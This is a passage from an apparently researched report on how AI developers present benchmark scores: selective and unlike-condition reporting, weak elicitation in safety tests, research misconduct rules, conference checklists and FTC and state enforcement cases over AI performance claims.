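### Evidence that only insiders hold

Outsiders can partly test the second reading by running the released Maverick model, whose weights are public, on the benchmarks in Meta's table under the conditions Meta stated. Scores close to the published ones would suggest that Meta had not substituted specialised variants. Much lower scores would suggest that it had, although a different harness or prompt could also lower them.

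The Arena's operators have the private score of every variant that got enough votes. Without Meta's help, they could use these scores to check whether the experimental Maverick ranked highest of the 27 variants, and by how much. If it won by 100 points, Meta had found a version that voters clearly preferred. If several others were within ten points of it, luck may have decided which one reached the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues counted the variants without access to these scores.

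Outsiders would find it harder to establish whether Meta's training data contained test questions, as they would with any developer. The public record also doesn't show why the launch statement quoted a score for a model that people couldn't get. Meta's staff may have thought the word "experimental" was warning enough, or they may have expected most readers to miss it. A regulator deciding whether the claim was deceptive might not need to know which, but anyone accusing Meta's staff of dishonesty would. The evidence would be in drafts of the launch statement, messages between the people who approved it, and testimony from the engineers who knew which variant had produced each score.

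## Reviews of what papers and model reports leave out

Outsiders can count the omissions in what a company publishes, even without seeing its private scores. Several researchers have done this for academic papers and model reports.

*Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, a small early survey by Trosten, covers eight practices in how researchers evaluate new methods. Six are visible in a paper: giving a score without a measure of uncertainty, running no significance test, publishing no code, omitting details of the method, omitting details of the data, and making unsupported claims about why the method works. Trosten did not try to count the other two, ignoring work from lesser-known laboratories and cherry-picking runs or datasets, because readers cannot see them in a paper.

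Trosten examined the five most cited papers from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and five more drawn at random from the 200 most cited. None of the ten gave a measure of uncertainty or a significance test, and three had no public code. The remaining three practices appeared 13 times out of a possible 30.

Trosten read the papers alone, and ten papers are too few to estimate a rate for the field. Only five of the ten were chosen at random, and even in a fully random sample, a result of ten out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

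*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a much larger review, found similar gaps. For the review, 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six major conferences. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, although people who build benchmarks might be expected to care most about measurement. The percentages are approximate, because when two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

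Leaving out error bars keeps readers from seeing how easily luck could explain a narrow lead, though it doesn't raise anyone's score. Trosten concedes that estimating uncertainty often means training a model several times, which many researchers lack the resources to do.

### Weak baselines and missing failures

A new method looks better when it is compared with a poor version of its rival. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured how often this happens in one specialised area, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. The rival in this area is standard numerical software, which can trade accuracy for speed. They therefore counted a comparison as fair only if it used an efficient standard method and matched the two methods on either accuracy or running time.

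Of 76 papers that claimed to beat standard software, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. Two were doubtful and 14 were fair. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons against stronger software, which did better in seven. One method that its developers had reported as 24 times faster was ten times slower in the rerun.

They also looked for results that researchers had left out of their papers. One popular family of methods is known to be slower than standard software at these problems. In a random sample of 60 papers using these methods, only seven compared their speed with that of standard software anywhere. Of the 76 papers claiming success, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

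The two groups differ partly by definition, because a paper could join the successful group only if it reported a speed comparison. But seven out of 60 is low on its own. It suggests selective reporting if the authors knew their methods were slower, which McGreivy and Hakim assume from the state of the field. They describe their findings as evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring selective reporting in machine learning. It is weak evidence of how often AI companies do it, because a research group solving fluid equations has different motives and readers from a company launching a chatbot.

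### Whether researchers accept these practices

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and notes that machine-learning researchers could easily run a similar study. No sound survey of this kind appears to exist for machine learning.

Conference checklists are a poor substitute because they record what authors say they left out, but not whether they think the omissions are acceptable. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes a checklist that authors had to complete when they submitted a paper on language processing. They had to state whether the paper included each item, but could answer "no". Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not publish them with the papers.

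The claim that the field tolerates these practices is therefore an inference. Papers with obvious omissions pass peer review and collect thousands of citations, and their authors rarely face sanctions. Trosten calls beating all competitors on the standard benchmarks "effectively a golden ticket to publication". Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that questionable practices have sometimes become more rewarding than heeding the many warnings against them.

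These critics disagree about what researchers are thinking, and none of them has survey data. Herrmann and colleagues believe the problem comes from a general lack of awareness, not deliberate acts. McGreivy and Hakim also stress good intentions, along with bad incentives. Trosten, however, thinks many researchers see the practices as a moral grey area, which implies that they know what they are doing.

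### Which results reach the launch page

A company launching a model has many benchmarks to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examined releases by six AI companies in the year to 21 October 2026 and found 39 that reported at least one public coding benchmark. Together, those 39 releases used 26 different coding benchmarks. If Northfield ran all 26 on Larch, it could publish only the eight best results without its table looking unusual, much as drug companies once left unfavourable trials unpublished.

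A missing benchmark is weak evidence of a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks. Several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so the test no longer separates them. A company might also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing. Readers cannot tell these reasons apart unless the company says which tests it ran.

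*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that companies report than on the ones they don't, as would be expected if companies train for certain benchmarks or publish only flattering results. The difference was in that direction but small, at 0.12 units on the study's capability scale. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

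That result counts against the view that selective reporting badly distorts the general picture of progress. But in this test a benchmark counts as reported if any leading company has ever published a score on it, so the test could easily miss a company that dropped a benchmark for one launch because its new model did badly. How often that happens is unknown, because outsiders can see only the results that companies publish.

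### Rows that compare unlike things

A launch table may compare results obtained under different conditions. In February 2025 xAI published a chart of scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The chart included Grok 3's score from a majority vote over 64 answers but omitted the corresponding score for OpenAI's o3-mini. With one answer per question, o3-mini at its highest setting scored higher than Grok 3. xAI did mention the vote in its announcement. When an OpenAI employee complained, an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

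A month later, Google handled the same problem better in its table for Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving single and multiple attempts separate rows. Gemini led the single-attempt row on GPQA-Diamond with 84.0%. It would have placed third if the rows had been combined, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% and Grok 3 scored 84.6% with multiple attempts. Google left Gemini's multiple-attempt cell blank.

Companies may also report scores on different sets of questions from the same benchmark. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, just above the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier. Anthropic's figure covered all 500 tasks, but OpenAI's covered only 477, as it had for o3. If GPT-5 had solved 15 or fewer of the other 23, its score on the full set would have been lower than Claude's. OpenAI disclosed the omission in a note,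 and Anthropic also noted on its launch page that OpenAI's scores used the smaller set.

Anthropic reported two scores on the same benchmark when it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The model solved 77.2% of the tasks under ordinary conditions and 82.0% with extra computing. For the higher score, the model made several attempts at each task, software discarded those that failed visible tests, and a scoring model picked one of the rest. Anthropic explained this in a note, but only the lower score was comparable with most rivals' results.

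Such settings have multiplied since. The podcast notes for *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) list launch pages whose conditions deserve attention. These conditions include Anthropic's use of review subagents (helper agents) for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's separate single-model and "Ultra" configurations of GPT-5.6. The problem also affects anyone who collects published scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gathered scores for 34 models but kept only 23 in its stricter set, which excluded duplicate entries at different computing levels along with some older models.

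The differences can be large. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AISI gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than testers normally allow and let each model submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains in points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
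|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. The gains from larger budgets vary a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figures rest on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, a more generous standard than most real uses allow. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it.

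Two equally good models could score 10 points apart on some benchmarks because one had a larger budget or more tries. The budget hardly matters on other benchmarks, so readers can't apply a standard correction. They need to know the test conditions for every score in a comparison, including the rivals' scores, which companies often copy from the rivals' own announcements.

### FrontierMath and its funder

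Sometimes the missing information is about the benchmark itself. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the release of o3. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this.

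Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it had made a mistake. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also withheld some problems from OpenAI to check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on the others, and it now states publicly what OpenAI can see.

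When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, it scored about 10%, well below the December result. The December result came from an earlier version of the model using more computing power, on an earlier and smaller set of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. McFadyen and colleagues confirmed that computing power alone can change a FrontierMath score by many points.

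Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", though they accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. Their verdict is too sweeping, because nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke the verbal agreement, and benchmarks need funding. But even without training on the test set, a developer with access could tune its model against it. Readers of the December announcement needed to know who had paid for the test and who could see the answers, and one sentence would have been enough to disclose both.

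### Tests where a low score helps the developer

Developers want high scores on a launch page, but they may want low ones in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This is because a high score can oblige a company, under its own safety policy, to add safeguards or delay the release. A developer can keep the score down by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or avoid a result by leaving out the test.

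Whether the same choice exaggerates a model's ability therefore depends on what the score is used for. Suppose Larch has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task in a test, and each attempt is independent. Northfield would report a score of about 20% if it allowed one attempt per task, and about 93% (1 − 0.8¹²) if it allowed twelve. The higher score would exaggerate what a customer gets from a single request if it appeared on a launch page, but it would be the more cautious figure in a safety test because it is closer to what a persistent criminal could achieve.

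The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models of 2025. OpenAI reported 12 attempts per hacking challenge, Google reported 10 to 50 in its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic reported 5 in a test of virology questions. OpenAI also used special prompts and versions of the model trained not to refuse, but did not say which tests it used them in. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud disclosed nothing about elicitation.

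Even careful testers may underestimate what a model can do. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on a set of hacking puzzles were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to gain more from large token budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget will increasingly understate their abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations of AI risk are biased towards underestimating the worst case.

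*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the closest comparison of published safety tests. It checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a list of details readers need to judge a chemical or biological test. Two of its three authors usually assessed each test separately, and the companies had a chance to object.

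Seven of the 23 criteria, including a full account of elicitation and an example question, went unmet in all three reports. At least one report partly met each of the other 16. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. All three reports came out before the checklist. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, and have the impression that reporting has improved over time.

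Reed and colleagues show how an omission can make a model seem less dangerous. Google compared Gemini's results with its earlier models' results but not with human experts'. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The other example is a virology test on which OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a format with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format that requires the model to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. There is no sign of concealment, since OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format only after OpenAI's report. But a reader of that report could still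 have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

More recent grades are poor. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade awarded. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index criticises xAI for having no data on whether its models can carry out AI research. The grades cover elicitation, outside testing and other matters, and they depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that tests well but publishes little could also fail.

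None of these reviews found that a developer had deliberately weakened a test. An auditor who suspected it could compare the effort behind a model's launch scores with the effort behind its safety scores. If Northfield gave Larch 10 million tokens and several attempts per problem for its launch table, but 1 million tokens and one attempt for its hacking tests, it would have to explain the difference. The comparison would be especially useful in the European Union, whose code of practice commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation in safety tests.

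### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have legitimate reasons for not publishing everything, such as commercial confidentiality. A prompt or scaffold that raises a score may also improve the product, so rivals would want to copy it. Reed and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gaps they found, though no company told them so.

OpenAI has cited confidentiality when limiting what outside testers can publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, testers who examined GPT-5 before its release were bound by non-disclosure agreements and needed the company's approval to publish their work. OpenAI also made the final decision on which of their findings appeared in its system card. Anthropic and xAI let testers publish after a company review that could result in redactions. Google did not name its outside testers, and its own staff wrote the reports on their findings.

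Security is a stronger reason to withhold details in tests of dangerous abilities. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could assist an attacker. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests removing sensitive details that are not central to the result and restricting who can read the riskiest reports. Reed and colleagues would let an independent party see the full procedure and state publicly whether it was sound. Publishing test questions also risks contamination, but they point out that publishing a single example carries little risk of it.

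Full logs are also so long that a company has to summarise them. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, one model could use up to 30 million tokens on each run, with five runs at each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. That is up to 15 billion tokens for one model on one benchmark under one set of conditions.

These reasons justify withholding prompts, dangerous details and raw logs from the general public. They are much less convincing as reasons to withhold the number of attempts, the token budget, the tasks left out of the score or the names of benchmarks the company ran but did not report. A company can usually give those facts in a few lines without helping an attacker, and rivals would learn little from them beyond how good the model really is.

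## Research misconduct rules and the defence of accepted practice

Even if investigators could prove from Northfield's complete logs that it had tested 27 variants and reported only the best, they would still have to decide whether that was research misconduct. Formal rules define the term narrowly. One of the main definitions is in Part 93 of Title 42 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to research supported by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The US health department (HHS) issued the current version as a rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which governs allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026.

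### The federal definition

The rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, carrying out, reviewing or reporting research. It does not include honest error or differences of opinion.

Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification matters more for benchmarks because it covers changing or leaving out results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate. A researcher can therefore falsify research even if every reported number is true. The research record includes online content as well as journal articles and laboratory notebooks, so a web page of scores could be part of it.

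A finding of misconduct also has three requirements, which eCFR's *Title 42*, the government's online edition of the regulations, still listed in August 2026:

1. The conduct departs significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
2. The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not.

Acting knowingly requires only awareness of the act, so investigators do not have to prove that a researcher thought it was wrong. Acting recklessly means carrying out or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

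### How custom becomes a defence

Every paper omits some results, such as crashed runs and early trials, and few readers would want them all. If misconduct rules did not refer to accepted practice, investigators could accuse almost any researcher of falsification by omission.

The requirement that misconduct depart from accepted practice may protect a bad practice because everyone follows it. A laboratory that reports only the best of 27 scores departs from accepted practice if its peers report all of theirs, but not if every laboratory does the same. The defence therefore gets stronger as the practice spreads and does more damage. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted the definition of misconduct to include questionable research practices. HHS declined, to stay consistent with the federal policy on research misconduct that the White House science office issued in 2000.

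However, it is not enough for a researcher to show that colleagues in the same specialty do the same thing. The 2024 rule defines accepted practices as those set by the rule itself and by the funding agencies, plus "commonly accepted professional codes or norms" within the "overarching community" that applies for and receives Public Health Service awards. Most of that community does biomedical research. A machine-learning group with an NIH grant might therefore have to meet standards that are common in medicine but rare at its own conferences. Some commenters found this definition too broad, but HHS kept it, citing the growing range of research disciplines.

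The words "codes or norms" also leave room to argue that a common practice is not necessarily an accepted one. Most of the psychologists in the survey mentioned earlier admitted to selective reporting, so it was common, but they may not have considered it proper. The rule includes no guidance on how investigators should treat a practice that researchers in a field criticise in print but rarely punish.

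### Three test cases

Suppose Northfield receives an NIH grant to study how well Larch answers questions about diagnosis, so the federal rule applies.

Northfield tests 27 variants on 500 questions and publishes the best score, 74%, without mentioning the others. Its staff clearly acted knowingly. Northfield could say that the model really did score 74%. An investigator could answer that the omitted scores would have shown readers that this figure was probably too high. The investigator has the better argument on falsification, because the definition expressly covers omissions. But Northfield has a plausible defence of accepted practice. Chatbot Arena, for example, openly lets developers test several variants in private and withdraw the ones that do badly. The outcome would probably depend on whether the investigator applied the standards of machine learning or of health research.

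Accidental contamination is easier to classify. If Northfield searched its training data carefully and missed some test questions, it made an honest error. If it knew that a supplier's data often contained test questions and didn't search, it was at least careless, but it may not have been reckless under the rule. Recklessness requires a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and an undetected leak doesn't fit those categories well, since nobody has made up, manipulated or left out a result. The case against Northfield would be much stronger if its staff had found the leak and omitted it from the paper. The rule may be more lenient towards a developer that never looks for leaks, or never reads its agents' transcripts, than towards one that looks and conceals what it finds. Commenters asked for examples to distinguish careless from reckless supervision. In response, HHS reworded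 the definition of recklessness but included no examples in it.

Finally, suppose Northfield tunes one variant for diagnosis and another for drug interactions, and prints both scores in a column headed "Larch". Both scores are accurate, but the table attributes them to a single model that doesn't exist. Of the three examples, this is the clearest case of falsification if the staff knew what they were doing, and custom is a weak defence. Even the Arena's operators, who allowed Meta's private tests, objected that Meta had not made it clear enough that its entry was a customised model. LeCun's remark that Meta's team used different models for different benchmarks might describe a table like this one, but no competent body has found that Meta published one. He called the results "fudged", which suggests that he did not consider the practice normal.

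A note identifying the variant behind each score would remove most of the case against Northfield. Running one model with different amounts of compute is also easier to defend, because companies often do it openly.

### Whether the field ever accepted these practices

Critics can reply that machine learning's written norms prove it never accepted testing on training data. Canary strings exist to prevent it, and the International Network's guidance describes failing to keep tuning and test data separate as a consequential mistake. If accepted practice means professional codes and norms, such guidance should count for more than what researchers do when nobody is checking, even if many of them ignore it.

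This argument is convincing for deliberate training on test questions. It is less convincing for reporting the best of many runs, because the field's written rules mostly encourage disclosure and excuse authors who don't provide it. It fails for training on similar tasks, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues openly defend. An accused researcher could also quote the guidance that the critics rely on, which describes the mistake as one of the most common, to show what the field tolerates.

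A company that advertises its scores could not rely on this defence in consumer law, where industry custom is no general excuse.

### Who has to follow the federal rule

Most published AI benchmark scores fall outside the rule, because it covers only research connected to Public Health Service support. It also defines research as work on biological causes, functions or effects, diseases, treatments and related matters. An industrial laboratory must comply if it applies for or receives such support, so the rule would cover Northfield's study of diagnosis but not its GPQA and SWE-bench scores, which it funded with investors' money. The National Science Foundation, which funds much academic computer science in the US, has a separate rule based on the same 2000 policy, but that rule also depends on public funding.

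Where the federal health rule does apply, the institution usually investigates first, so Northfield would investigate its own staff and HHS could review the result. The investigators would have to prove misconduct, but if an accused researcher claimed to have the relevant records and refused to hand them over, the refusal would itself be evidence of it. A finding must also identify the individuals responsible, which is difficult when dozens of people helped produce a launch table.

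Such investigations are rare. According to HHS, 6,394 institutions had registered under the rule by March 2024, and institutions reported 121 investigations for 2023. Institutions may set stricter standards, so a university could discipline a researcher for tuning on a test set even if the conduct did not meet the federal definition.

### The European code

*The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, the federation of European academies, defines falsification more broadly. Its definition includes "changing, omitting, or suppressing data or results without justification" and does not require that the conduct depart from accepted practice. Northfield would have to justify leaving out 26 scores, and the fact that others do the same would be a weak justification.

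Custom still has some influence because, under the code, researchers should report results in a way that fits their discipline's accepted norms. They should also report them in a way that helps others verify or replicate the work, where applicable. A table of results could meet the first standard but not the second.

The code also lists "other unacceptable practices", which are less serious than misconduct. They include misusing statistics, citing selectively, misrepresenting research achievements or data, and withholding results without justification. These categories fit the benchmark practices much better than the federal definition does. But the boundary is unclear, because omitting results without justification is falsification while withholding them without justification is on the lesser list. Northfield's best-of-27 score could arguably belong in either category. The code allows punishment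 for only the most serious forms of these lesser breaches, and recommends training and supervision for the rest.

The code covers private and publicly funded research, so it applies in principle to a company laboratory. But ALLEA describes it as a framework for self-regulation, and procedures for handling breaches differ between countries and institutions. A company that hasn't adopted the code faces no penalty under it for ignoring it.

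### What conferences require

Machine-learning conferences can impose rules on company researchers whom the federal rule does not cover, because everyone who submits a paper has to accept the conference's terms. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires a checklist with every paper. The table lists four of the points in NeurIPS's guidelines that relate to benchmark scores.

| What authors should address | What a candid answer could reveal |
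|---|---|
| How they split their data and chose their settings | Test-set tuning |
| Whether they give error bars, and what these measure | A lead that luck could explain |
| Whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed ones | Selective reporting |
| Whether the main claims match the results | Exaggeration |

NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but it rarely penalises the answers. According to its 2026 paper template, answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, and authors may omit error bars if the extra runs would cost too much. However, a "no" on whether the claims match the results, or on whether others could reproduce the results, "will not be perceived well". NeurIPS tells reviewers to be lenient about "no" answers even in its track for papers on evaluations and datasets. In its 2026 call for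 papers, it only "strongly recommended" that authors in its reproducibility track share their code.

Leniency is meant to encourage honest answers, since authors who feared rejection for a "no" would be tempted to write "yes". The conference also publishes the final checklist with the paper, so readers can see what the authors admitted. But the question about failed experiments covers only the computing they used, so authors can answer it fully without revealing any unfavourable scores.

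Other venues have copied this approach. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers on language processing, based its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

NeurIPS's *Code of Conduct* prohibits fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in papers and presentations, including demonstrations and posters. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) defines falsification as "intentional misrepresentation" of results, supporting data or references, and misrepresentation as a false statement. This is narrower than the federal definition. It leaves out recklessness, and an author who reports a true score while hiding 26 others may not have made a false statement. But it includes no test of accepted practice, so an author who lied about the number of runs could not argue in defence that others do the same. These rules apply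 to a company's launch page or model report only if the company submits the work to the conference.

### Sanctions

The NeurIPS programme chairs investigate suspected breaches and recommend a sanction, and the board decides by majority vote. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban, and the conference may also inform the person's employer or funder. Under the conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), organisers may also revoke a paper's publication for breaches of the ethics code, which says authors should disclose enough for others to reproduce their results. The handbook sets out specific penalties for plagiarism and for collusion between authors and reviewers, but none for misreported evaluations.

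Neither the integrity policy nor the handbook mentions a case in which the conference punished anyone for a misleading benchmark score. Investigations are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that it never has.

Conferences act on some other breaches. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading conference, both treat citations invented by AI as grounds for rejection or retraction. Enforcement is contested, however. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes a dispute over whether researchers should lose accepted papers that contain invented references or be allowed to correct them. An outside analysis had found at least 53 such papers from NeurIPS 2025. In June 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 position papers, 18.4% of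 those submitted, under its policy on AI-written text. It asked authors for evidence of substantial human work on another 123.

Organisers are therefore willing to punish authors in large numbers when they can detect the breach from the paper. They can look up a citation, but to prove that authors had hidden 26 unfavourable scores, they would need the experiment logs. The NeurIPS integrity policy gives them no express power to demand those logs.

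## Enforcement cases over AI performance claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceptive advertising and, unlike a conference, can demand experiment logs. It doesn't need to prove that a company departed from accepted practice or meant to deceive anyone. The FTC has brought several cases over claims about what AI products can do, but no regulator appears to have brought one over a leading developer's benchmark table. Predictions about how such a case would go have to be based on the legal tests and a few settlements over similar claims.

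### The test for deceptive advertising

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that deception has three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances could be misled in this way.
3. The statement or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

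The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive anyone or that any customer believed the claim. It considers the overall impression that an advertisement makes. If reasonable people could understand the advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. An advertisement can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

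The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to advertise something its customers don't care about. A company can offer evidence that a claim was not material.

Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. "Larch will change how you think about code" would be puffery, while "Larch solves 74% of SWE-bench Verified" would not. Whether a slogan between these extremes counts as puffery depends on what surrounds it. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. The FTC might treat "the world's best coding model" similarly if the phrase appeared above a table of scores.

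In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) also requires advertisers to substantiate objective claims, which means having a reasonable basis for each claim before publishing it. A company that says "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. If the advertisement does not indicate how much support exists, the FTC decides what basis is reasonable from the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable.

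The last factor gives industry custom some weight. Northfield could call experts to testify that developers normally rely on one run of a public benchmark. The FTC could cite the field's own written guidance against tuning on the test set. It could also argue that a company that can afford to train a language model can easily afford one more test on a few hundred unused questions.

Evidence gathered later does not excuse a company that had none when it made the claim, but it may persuade the FTC not to sue. If Northfield advertised a lucky score and a later test on new questions confirmed it, the FTC would probably drop the matter.

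### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold software meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an official analysis of the settlement, describes the company's claim that the detector was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the FTC's announcement, an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the tests the FTC cites, it correctly classified non-academic text about 53% of the time.

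Workado had also said that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while the company's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text.

Of the settled cases, Workado's is the closest parallel to a benchmark score. A model can do well on material like its training data and badly on what customers give it, so a company misleads customers if it presents the first result as the model's general accuracy. However, the FTC's analysis does not establish that Workado's detector reached 98% even on academic writing, so the company may not have had an accurate score to misapply.

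Workado agreed to an order that did not require it to pay any money. It may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The proposed order was to last 20 years and also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making such a claim. Each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088. The three commissioners approved the final order unanimously after considering two public comments.

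The order does not specify how much evidence would have been enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about both testing and training. For a language model, that would include what the developer did to keep test questions out of the training data.

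### IntelliVision's claim about its rank

IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software for home security systems, advertised "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for this, or for its claim of zero gender or racial bias. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. The company settled, and the FTC finalised the order the following month.

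The FTC drew on public test results from NIST, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. NIST continually compares facial recognition software, much as a leaderboard does. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the last version IntelliVision submitted to one of NIST's tests did not rank in the top 100 on a common measure of error.

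A regulator can use an independent ranking as evidence against a company that claims to rank near the top. This would be harder with language models, because rankings differ between benchmarks and a developer can usually find one where its model does well. A claim to lead one named benchmark is easier to support than a claim to lead the market.

### Pieces Technologies and the hallucination rate

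Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospitals. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI system. The two limits are equal, and a reader could not tell from them how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one.

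In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies under the state's consumer protection law. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports the allegation that the company's figures for its hallucination rate were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law or misstating the rate, and said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement.

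Pieces paid no penalty in its settlement with Texas, but it took on new duties, which Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) describes. If the company advertises a metric or benchmark, it must disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers about potentially harmful uses of its products, and the state can demand proof of compliance indefinitely.

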